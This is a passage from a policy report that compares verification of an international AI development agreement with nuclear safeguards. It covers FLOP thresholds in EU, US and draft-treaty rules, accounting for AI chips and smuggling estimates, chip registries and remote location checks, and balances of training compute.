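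Seals can break by accident, so a broken seal or a gap in a recording does not prove that anyone has removed material. Inspectors measure the item again to find out. Where that is difficult, the agency normally uses two containment or surveillance measures together to increase confidence in the results and reduce the need to remeasure.

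## How much undeclared computing would matter

A verifier of an AI agreement would need a counterpart to the significant quantity used in nuclear safeguards, which is 8 kg for plutonium. Without one, it could find a gap in a developer's accounts but could not tell whether the gap was big enough to hide anything dangerous.

### Chips, FLOP or capability

The danger comes from what a trained model can do. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) agreement, would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

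Tests of a finished model are also an incomplete guide to whether it is dangerous. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites Luca Righetti's point that a model which fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Capability is also hard to account for because the capabilities of two weak models do not add up to those of a strong one. Nuclear inspectors account for the plutonium needed to make a bomb, and an AI verifier likewise needs to account for something that goes into making a capable model.

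FLOP can be summed, and models trained with more of them tend to be more capable, so most treaty proposals use training compute as a first filter for risk. Some researchers would also consider the quality of the training data or the design of the model, but neither has a standard measure.

A number of chips looks more like a quantity of plutonium, since both are stocks of physical objects. But how much computing a hidden stock of chips can do depends on how long it runs:

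chips needed = FLOP threshold / (peak speed × utilization × time available)

The number of undeclared chips that would be dangerous depends on how many FLOP would be dangerous and how long detection would take. At 40 percent utilization, about 800 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. Reaching it in 30 days would require about 9,600. A verifier certain to find any hidden cluster within a month could therefore tolerate a cluster twelve times as large as a verifier that needed a year could.

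### What the existing thresholds are for

Several laws already use FLOP thresholds to determine what a developer has to do. In the European Union, the lower threshold is 10²³ FLOP, which is roughly the compute used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A model above the threshold that can generate language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose, and its developer must document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarize the training data. The Commission had suggested 10²² FLOP in a working paper earlier in 2025, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) recounts, and raised the figure tenfold in the final guidelines.

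EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches the capabilities of the most advanced models and so poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than its training compute implies, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

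California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The same figure appeared in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, and in a reporting requirement in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

All these laws rely mainly on developers to report that they have crossed a threshold. A treaty between rivals could not rely mainly on such reports, and its threshold would have to mark the smallest hidden training run worth finding. MIRI's draft treaty is the most detailed attempt to set such thresholds. It has three thresholds in FLOP and a limit on chips in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing speed of one H100 chip.

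| Rule | Threshold | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Evaluations, incident reports, security |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Incident reports and, for the largest developers, a published safety framework |
| MIRI draft, monitored training | 10²² FLOP | Prior approval by US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
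| MIRI draft, further training of existing models | 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| MIRI draft, new models | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| MIRI draft, chips | 16 H100-equivalents | Chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |

Scher and colleagues give a reason for each number. The ban at 10²⁴ FLOP is slightly below what near-frontier models needed in August 2025 (DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴). The separate limit on further training exists because developers have already released many powerful models. An agreement cannot recall those models, but it might stop people from improving them much. Models trained with 10²² FLOP had so far seemed harmless, and a hobbyist is unlikely to reach that level by accident. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

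The draft's chip limit is meant to make cheating slow. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They assume 50 percent utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic behind the figure of 10¹⁵. On the same assumptions, the 16 chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, so an unmonitored cluster of the largest permitted size could be used to break the ban on further training of existing models in under three months. The limit protects the ban on new models much better, because breaking that ban would take two years.

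Other proposals differ widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight, four of which specify thresholds. The total compute above which training would be illegal ranges from 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft to 10²⁷ FLOP in two others, a factor of a thousand. By comparison, the disputed figures for the plutonium needed to make a bomb, 8 kg and 2 to 3 kg, differ by a factor of about three or four.

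The two proposals with a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP also limit processing speed, one to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and the other to 10²⁰. These limits set a minimum time for reaching the banned total. Even at full utilization, a cluster at the lower limit would need about three years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, and one at the higher limit would need 116 days. A verifier could plan inspections around those times, provided nobody had hidden a faster cluster.

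### Training time as conversion time

The IAEA sets its detection deadlines partly by conversion time, an estimate of how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium or high enriched uranium that is already metal, and one to three weeks for oxides and other unirradiated compounds. It rises to one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and to three to twelve months for low enriched or natural uranium.

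The nearest equivalent for AI is the time a hidden cluster needs to complete a prohibited training run. Ten thousand chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at 40 percent utilization. They reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days.

| Chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
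| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |

Many of these times fall in the same range as the nuclear ones, so monthly or quarterly checks would be frequent enough in some cases. Both estimates are for a well-prepared violator. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built its conversion plants, rehearsed the process with dummy material and finished the bomb's other components. The 29-day estimate applies to a developer whose data and software are ready and whose run doesn't fail.

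But training time depends on the size of the hidden cluster, which inspectors don't know, unlike the form of the material on which a nuclear conversion time depends. A violator with ten times as many chips needs a tenth of the time. Investigations would have to be fast as well. At the THORP reprocessing plant, staff took 34 days to find the leak after their accounts showed a 3 percent loss, and 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in less time. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that a regime which detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

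### The falling cost of a given capability

The main objection to any FLOP threshold is that the amount of computing developers need to produce a given capability falls every year as they find better algorithms and data. The minimum possible amount is unknown, whereas physics fixes the minimum amount of plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction in a given bomb design.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If 10²⁵ FLOP is the right threshold today, the right one in two years is 10²⁵/3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁴. The same 10,000 chips would reach it in 3.2 days, so a verifier would have to check about every three days instead of once a month.

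The rate is uncertain. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The threshold after two years would be about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with a 14-month halving time and about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP with a 5-month one. The estimate is also old for this field, since it is based on models from 2012 to 2023, before developers relied heavily on the newer methods described below.

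Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues credited the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, with a 7.2-fold reduction in the computing needed, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A state that secretly found a similar improvement would know that the agreed threshold had become too high and would have a strong reason not to disclose it.

A lower threshold also requires more accurate accounts. A developer running 100,000 of these chips for a year performs about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Under the 3.29σ rule, an inspector has a 95 percent chance of noticing that 10²⁵ FLOP are missing only if σ is no more than 0.24 percent of that total. Two years later, when the threshold has fallen to 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, σ would have to be no more than 0.03 percent. The largest plutonium plants needed about the same accuracy to meet the IAEA's original guidelines,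 and none could achieve it.

Three techniques further weaken the connection between a model's training compute and what it can do.

In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model acquires some of the stronger one's abilities, but its training compute total doesn't include the computing used to train the stronger one. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to address this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing used to train the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

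Reinforcement learning improves an existing model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. A compute threshold can count this training, as California's does, but rules differ on how much of it someone may do to another developer's model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's obligations only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 33 times the amount at which the MIRI draft would ban further training.

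Inference-time compute is the computing a finished model does when someone uses it. Letting a model work longer on a problem can produce better answers with no new training, so a limit on training runs would not reveal the gain. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that agreements may eventually have to focus on inference or on training done after the initial run. MIRI's later draft still concentrates on training, on the grounds that in August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially just by running. Stronger models have since made that assumption harder to rely on.

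### Revising the threshold, or setting it low

Supporters of thresholds know that the figures will go out of date, and most proposals include a way to change them. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would let an international agency lower the limit to offset better algorithms, or raise it if that were safe. Scholefield and colleagues found one proposal for a yearly review by the parties in Geneva, and another for revisions as often as every couple of months.

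The EU's experience with updating its threshold is discouraging. The law requires the Commission to amend the 10²⁵ figure when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware, and the Commission can do so without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that by July 2025 France and Germany were pressing for a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months and the Commission had not committed to an update. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of the law as of 27 July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*).

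A treaty would probably be harder to amend. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. Either country could therefore block a revision that hurt its own developers.

The EU case also shows that whether a threshold has to rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. The systemic-risk category is for the most advanced models, so its threshold has to rise as developers train larger ones. A treaty threshold meant to keep a particular capability out of reach has to fall, because better algorithms make smaller runs more dangerous. Setting the threshold relative to the frontier, say at a tenth of the largest declared run, would work for the EU but not for such a treaty. If the treaty froze the size of the largest run, the relative threshold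 would stay fixed while algorithms kept improving.

The alternative is to set the threshold low enough to leave a margin. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a tenfold margin lasts 2.1 years and a hundredfold margin 4.2 years. Another advance on the scale of the transformer would use up most of a tenfold margin at once. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used about three times the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so at that rate a developer could have matched it within the limit by late 2025. Few people would call DeepSeek-V3 a catastrophic danger, so this does not make the limit unsafe, but nobody knows how much margin remains. Lower limits also bring more harmless research under supervision and require the verifier to search for smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as thresholds fall, the search for hidden sites will be the first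 part of an agreement to fail.

Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes training more efficient, to slow the fall in the computing needed for a given capability. They would also monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, partly to find out how much can be achieved with that much computing, so that the technical body could adjust the thresholds. If the ban worked, the agreement could rely on a roughly fixed quantity of computing. But the verifier would have to detect forbidden research as well as forbidden training runs, and ideas can't be tracked by material accounting.

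### The politics of the number

Nuclear safeguards have also depended on political judgment. Physics determines how much plutonium a particular weapon design needs, but people chose 8 kg as the amount to guard against. Daley gives an example from 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. Both governments based their numbers on how much uncertainty they would accept, not on seismology. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

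Governments could agree on an AI threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP without scientific proof, much as they agreed on 8 kg of plutonium. If 8 kg is three times too high, it has been since the 1970s, and inspectors can allow for that. But a FLOP threshold that is right on the day of signing may be nine times too high two years later, and governments would have to renegotiate it for each correction.

How much undeclared computing matters depends on the agreement's purpose. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would keep developing AI but give each other advance notice of large training runs. A threshold relative to the frontier would suit that purpose, because a country trying to get ahead would still want to use as much computing as it could, however efficient its algorithms. Such a threshold would not suit a ban on reaching a particular capability, because a violator would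 need only enough computing to reach it, and that amount keeps falling.

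## Accounting for AI chips

Of everything an AI agreement might track, chips are the most like the fuel assemblies in a power reactor. They are separate objects, a manufacturer can number each one, and a stock of them does not grow by itself. A verifier could therefore use item accountancy, in which the books should balance exactly:

missing chips = opening stock + chips made or imported − chips exported − chips scrapped − closing stock

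Suppose a country starts the year with 1,000,000 AI chips, makes or imports 400,000, exports 50,000 and scraps 30,000. It should end with 1,320,000. If the year-end inventory is 1,319,000, 1,000 chips are unaccounted for, and measurement error cannot explain the gap. Someone has to find the cause, even if it turns out to be only a clerical mistake.

This works only if every term is a count, and outsiders can currently do little more than estimate them.

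| Term | Who knows it | What outsiders have now | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | Owners, and designers from their sales records | Estimates of past sales | Comparing owners' first declarations with sales records |
| Made | Chip designers and factories | Estimates from revenue and prices | Counting at the factory |
| Imported or exported | Sellers, buyers and customs offices | The declared value of servers | Comparing the records at both ends |
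| Scrapped | Owners | Assumed lifetimes | Witnessing the destruction |
| Closing stock | Data center operators | Estimates of past sales | Looking for randomly chosen chips |

### Counting production

*Methodology*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, explains how to estimate chip production from outside the companies. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch divides revenue from AI chips by an estimated average price. Epoch estimates that Nvidia earned about $126 billion from its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The count depends heavily on the price used, since that revenue represents 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each and about 5 million at $25,000. A wrong price causes a systematic error because it affects the count for every chip of that type.

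Epoch's model can be checked against Nvidia's published totals. Nvidia said that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. The model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8 percent too high and 15 percent too low. Its combined total was only 2 percent too low, perhaps because it assigned some revenue to the wrong generation. An error of 5 percent in the total is therefore plausible for a company that discloses this much.

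Most estimates are rougher. Epoch AI's database *AI Chip Sales* gives 90 percent confidence intervals that mostly span a factor of about two, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 20 percent. For the Chinese company Huawei, Epoch relies on other analysts' figures. A verifier of a US-China agreement would thus have some of its weakest outside data on China.

The parties would also have to agree on what counts as one chip. Nvidia, for example, counted 6 million Blackwell chips because it treated the two pieces of silicon in each unit as separate chips.

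An agreement could replace the estimates with a count at the factory. In a design Baker described in 2023, instruments on the chip-making machines record output, while inspectors compare it with the factory's purchases of materials and monitor what leaves the factory. But an exact production count does not show who ends up with the chips. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. TSMC's production total could have been correct even if its records listed the front companies as the buyers.

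### From the factory to the data center

A chip usually goes from the factory to a company that builds servers, and then to a cloud provider or another buyer, sometimes through resellers. The records can fail at any of these handovers. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to an intermediary that was sending them on to China. Epoch estimates that this was roughly 80,000 chips.

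Comparing two countries' customs records is a check like the shipper-receiver difference in nuclear accounts. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs records can also differ for innocent reasons, such as different rules on a shipment's value or origin. The comparison was informative partly because selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so importers had little reason to hide them. If China had agreed to limit its own stock, smugglers would have tried to deceive both customs offices.

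After a chip has been resold several times, it may be unclear who has to report it missing. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, whoever owns it. That body could be the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, or the chip designers, or a trusted third party.

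### Failed and scrapped chips

Recording stolen chips as scrapped is an easy way to remove them from the books, like recording stolen plutonium as waste. Epoch's database does not subtract retired chips, and its methodology puts the typical life of an Nvidia chip at three to six years. With a steady stock of 1,000,000 chips, owners would therefore scrap between 167,000 and 333,000 a year.

Owners scrap far fewer chips today because most chips are new. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the number of chips grew at that rate, owners would scrap about 6 percent of the stock each year with a three-year chip life and 0.4 percent with a six-year life. An agreement that stopped the growth would make scrapping one of the largest terms in the balance.

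Owners could also hide the removal of working chips by reporting that they failed early. If 2 percent of a million chips actually fail each year, owners who reported 3 percent could remove 10,000 working chips. A verifier could compare failure rates between owners, but heat, workload and maintenance vary from site to site, so a somewhat high rate is weak evidence of this. Baker proposes using inspectors or cameras to monitor the destruction of retired chips. Another option is to require owners to store them until they are obsolete. Inspectors would also have to read the number on each chip, because otherwise an owner could destroy a broken chip in place of a working one.

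### A registry compared with an estimate

A registry lists every chip with its identifier, model, owner and location. Suppose a registry lists 1,000,000 chips, of which 10,000 are missing. If inspectors look for 300 chips chosen at random from the registry, the chance that they find all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. They therefore have about a 95 percent chance of discovering that at least one chip is missing.

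Suppose there is no registry. The verifier estimates from production data that the country should have 1,000,000 chips, with a standard deviation of 5 percent, and compares this with a count of the chips the country presents. Even if that count is perfect, the difference between the two figures has a standard deviation (σ) of 50,000 chips. The shortfall must therefore reach about 164,500 chips, by the 3.29σ rule, for the verifier to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it.

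| Chips missing out of 1,000,000 | Random checks needed with a trusted registry (95% detection) | Chance of detection with a production estimate (5% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 3,000 | 5% |
| 10,000 | about 300 | 7% |
| 50,000 | 59 | 26% |
| 164,500 | 17 | 95% |

However, inspectors can look only for chips in the registry. If 10,000 chips were never registered, all 300 checks will still succeed. Comparing the registry with production could reveal the missing chips, but with a 5 percent error the chance of detection is only 7 percent. Raising it to 95 percent would require a production count with a σ of about 3,000 chips, or 0.3 percent, so the registry can be trusted only if chips are counted accurately at the factory.

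The number of checks also depends on how small a loss inspectors need to detect. To detect a loss of 16 chips, the most that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored facilities, they would have to check about 170,000 of the million chips.

Real registries also contain mistakes. If one entry in 1,000 is wrong for an innocent reason, such as a chip being away for repair, a sample of 300 has a 26 percent chance of including at least one such error. The verifier would have to trace each missing chip before drawing any conclusion. Random checks also require a lot of travel. If the chips are in 100 data centers, checking 300 at random means visiting nearly every site to check about three chips at each. Checking 300 chips at one site would require less travel, but it would miss a loss anywhere else.

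### The world's stock and the smuggled chips

Epoch estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It calls this roughly 3 percent of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. In July, the New York Times cited Epoch for a total of about 20 million chips, as quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026). These totals have different dates and may use different units.

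Epoch combined two indirect estimates to get the smuggling figure, rather than calculating it as the gap in a balance. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents reported in indictments and news stories as diverted or missing, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Epoch assumes that investigators detect between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents.

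Two other estimates are broadly similar. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the estimate through 2025 and got 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure and Epoch borrowed part of its method.

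A production-based balance would probably have missed these losses. With a 5 percent error on 22 million chips, σ is 1.1 million, and a loss has to reach 3.6 million for a 95 percent chance of detection. The chance of detecting a loss of 660,000 chips is about 15 percent, rising to 42 percent for the upper figure of 1.6 million. But if a trusted registry had listed all the chips and 3 percent were missing from their recorded locations, about 100 random checks would have been enough to find a missing one.

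Comparing lists is much easier, as the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, shows. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to reporting that Epoch quotes, while Nvidia catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites. Checking seven randomly chosen chips from the import list would have had a 96 percent chance of finding at least one missing. The gap of 50,000 does not prove smuggling, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of those chips reached China.

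### Baker's inspections and Krawec's inventory report

Baker built the 2023 design almost entirely from methods that states had accepted in nuclear arms control. The aim was to show that reliable chip accounting was possible, not to recommend a policy. States would report the location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, and would also report the machines that make such chips. They could keep data-center chips only in factories, data centers, storage sites and scrapping facilities, or in transit between them for a limited time.

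Inspectors would make several kinds of visit. To detect diversion, they would ask the operator to show them a random sample of chips, chosen by identifier. To find unlisted chips, they would count the chips in server rooms, read some of the identifiers and search rooms that supposedly contain none. They would also examine a sample for tampering. Baker counted at least five layers of defence against large numbers of chips at undeclared locations, and three against tampering. These layers may not be independent, because a government that can deceive inspectors may also be able to interfere with their cameras.

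Baker also estimated the workload, using deliberately high numbers. If the world had 2.5 billion relevant chips and a violation required 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year, inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of detection. By comparison, Baker estimated that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year, plus 25,000 seals. If there were 20 million chips and a violation involved 10,000 of them, the same formula gives about 4,600 checks a year. Because 10,000 chips could finish a dangerous training run in a month, inspectors might need to repeat the checks monthly, which would bring the total to about 55,000 a year. Either number is manageable for an organization the size of the IAEA.

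Krawec's 2026 mapping starts from the IAEA's procedures and sorts the 24 tools by whether their information comes from states, the agency's own inspections, or other sources such as news and satellite images. Krawec then assessed how technically complex each AI counterpart would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would want it and how soon it could start.

In the "hardware inventory report", a developer or data center operator would list its AI chips, ordinary processors, server boards, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems. It would send the report confidentially to a central authority, since companies might refuse to publish it.

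Krawec rated the report's feasibility as low because no such authority exists. This obstacle is political, and national governments could overcome part of it by compelling their own companies to report. The proposal is also limited because an inventory supplies only the closing stock. Without records of receipts and shipments, a hardware report would show what hardware a data center has, but not how much should be there.

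### Checking locations remotely

Inspectors could avoid many visits if chips could report their location. In the most discussed method, a trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a signal to a chip, which replies using a secret key that identifies it. The delay limits the chip's possible distance from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. This is precise enough to rule out a distant country, but not to identify a building. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS is no substitute because its signals are too weak to pass through data center walls and are easy to fake.

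CSET compared location methods and concluded that these delay checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads, would be the most robust and feasible combination. It also warned that policymakers had paid too little attention to the checks' shortcomings. Avellar (2026) notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* one such shortcoming, which is that the checks provide little information about chips in shipment or in warehouses. Remote video tours are cheaper than visits, but an owner can stage them or generate false footage with AI.

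A chip that fails to answer may be switched off, broken, in storage or stolen. If 3 percent of a million chips are offline, inspectors have 30,000 silent chips to explain. But they can limit their checks to those chips, assuming that the ones that answered were genuine. If 10,000 of the silent chips were stolen, checking eight silent chips at random would have a 96 percent chance of revealing the loss. Sampling from the whole registry would take about 300 checks to reach a similar chance.

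### Chip tracking law in late 2026

Congress is close to requiring such checks for exported chips. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a group of chip bills in the annual defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval needed. Congress has passed the defense bill every year for more than half a century, but the package was not yet law on 5 December.

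One of the bills, the Chip Security Act, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections should be random or at very short notice, since owners could otherwise prepare for them. This is correct, because the figure of 300 checks holds only if the owner cannot predict which chips inspectors will choose. An earlier version of the bill specified that it did not require a "kill switch" to disable chips, according to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*.

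The industry has made conflicting statements about whether tracking is feasible. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could implement them. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

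The Commerce Department has also acted without Congress. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, reported an interim rule in November. But enforcement is a weak point. Avellar describes BIS as short of money and dependent on outdated technology, and CNAS (2025) attributes large-scale smuggling partly to BIS's lack of resources.

These measures would create some of the tools for a chip balance but not the balance itself. They apply to exports, while Epoch estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. They also support one country's controls against another. Chow (2026) reported in July, in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, that China had denounced the plan to add the bills to the defense package. China would hardly accept a registry run by the US Commerce Department as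 neutral evidence.

### How a registry could fail

The first inventory cannot be checked against an earlier one. Chip designers' sales records would help check owners' declarations, but they do not show where resold or smuggled chips went. Baker's location rule would partly address this gap because any data-center chip found outside a declared site would be a violation, even if it had never been registered.

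Unlike plutonium, chips made before the registry also become less of a concern over time. Most chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, and if the total stock doubles every nine months, these older chips fall to a sixteenth of it in three years. But their number falls only as they wear out, and better algorithms make each surviving chip more useful.

An owner could also show inspectors the same chips at two sites. Unique identifiers make this harder, because each number should appear at only one site. Baker would have inspectors watch the exits during a visit and require chips to stay at each site for a minimum time, so that an operator could not keep claiming that the selected chips had just left. With remote checks, the verifier could query every site at the same time.

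A more serious problem is that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key and put it in another device, which could then answer from the declared data center while the real chip was used elsewhere. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by characteristics of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. But in a registry of a million chips, wrongly rejecting even 0.1 percent of genuine ones would produce 1,000 false alarms in each full check.

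Finally, chips differ in performance. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, while Nvidia's H20, a less powerful version made for the Chinese market, performs about 15 percent as many. Ten thousand missing chips could therefore be equivalent to 23,000 H100s or to 1,500. Recording each chip's model and keeping a separate balance for each model solves this problem, much as nuclear inspectors group similar drums into strata. With ten models, checking 300 chips of each would take 3,000 checks.

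Adding different chip models together is harder, because arithmetic speed is only one measure of a chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the H20 may be better than the H100 at running finished AI models because of its fast memory. In November 2026, Epoch introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. A verifier would therefore need at least two totals, one for training AI models and one for running them.

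## Accounting for training compute

Inspectors can recount chips, but they cannot remeasure the computing those chips have already done, because computing is a flow, like electricity, and leaves no stock behind. Whereas a plutonium plant's operator who doubts the books can measure the tanks again, a verifier who doubts a developer's figures has only the readings, logs and files kept at the time.

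A balance is still possible, because a known set of chips can do only so much in a given period:

capacity of known chips = declared work + idle time + unexplained work

Each term is in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). The unexplained work corresponds to the MUF in a nuclear balance. If the declared work and idle time explain nearly all the capacity, too little remains for a large secret training run.

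Capacity is the easiest term to measure. Baker and colleagues suggest counting active chip-hours with electricity meters on the units that distribute power to the servers, and protecting the meters with cameras and tamper-evident packaging. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. The declared work is harder to measure, because a developer's records show how many operations a job required, while calculating the balance requires the number of chip-hours it should have taken.

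### How large a run the balance could miss

Suppose a data center has 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Over 720 hours, about a month, its capacity is 72 million chip-hours. If the chips were idle for 6 million chip-hours and the verifier estimates that the declared work took 63 million, 3 million are unexplained. If the error in that estimate has a standard deviation (σ) of 5 percent of capacity, or 3.6 million chip-hours, a gap of this size is ordinary for an honest developer.

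By the 3.29σ rule, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, hidden work would have to reach 16.5 percent of capacity for a 95 percent chance of detection. That is about 11.8 million chip-hours, enough for 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 percent utilization. The table compares this amount with two of the thresholds in laws and treaty proposals.

| Hidden run in one month (FLOP) | Share of capacity | Chance of detection if σ is 5% | σ needed for a 95% chance |
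|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1.0% | 7% | 0.3% |
| 10²⁵ | 9.6% | 61% | 2.9% |
| 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 16.5% | 95% | 5% |

The 5 percent figure is an assumption, but it shows how accurate the estimate has to be. If the error comes from a wrong assumption about utilization, it recurs every month, so the smallest amount inspectors could reliably detect would grow twelvefold over a year, to about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

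### Assuming that declared work ran efficiently

The simplest of the three methods that Baker and colleagues describe converts operations into chip-hours by assuming that the developer used its chips efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared model operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Model operations are the operations mathematically required to train or use a model. A verifier can calculate their number from the model and its data, or measure it by rerunning part of the job. The verifier can estimate a chip's peak speed by comparing the chip with a reference chip.

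The main difficulty is utilization, which Baker and colleagues put at below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the workload, hardware and software. Training runs commonly reach about 50 percent. Operators may accept lower utilization so that a service can answer users quickly.

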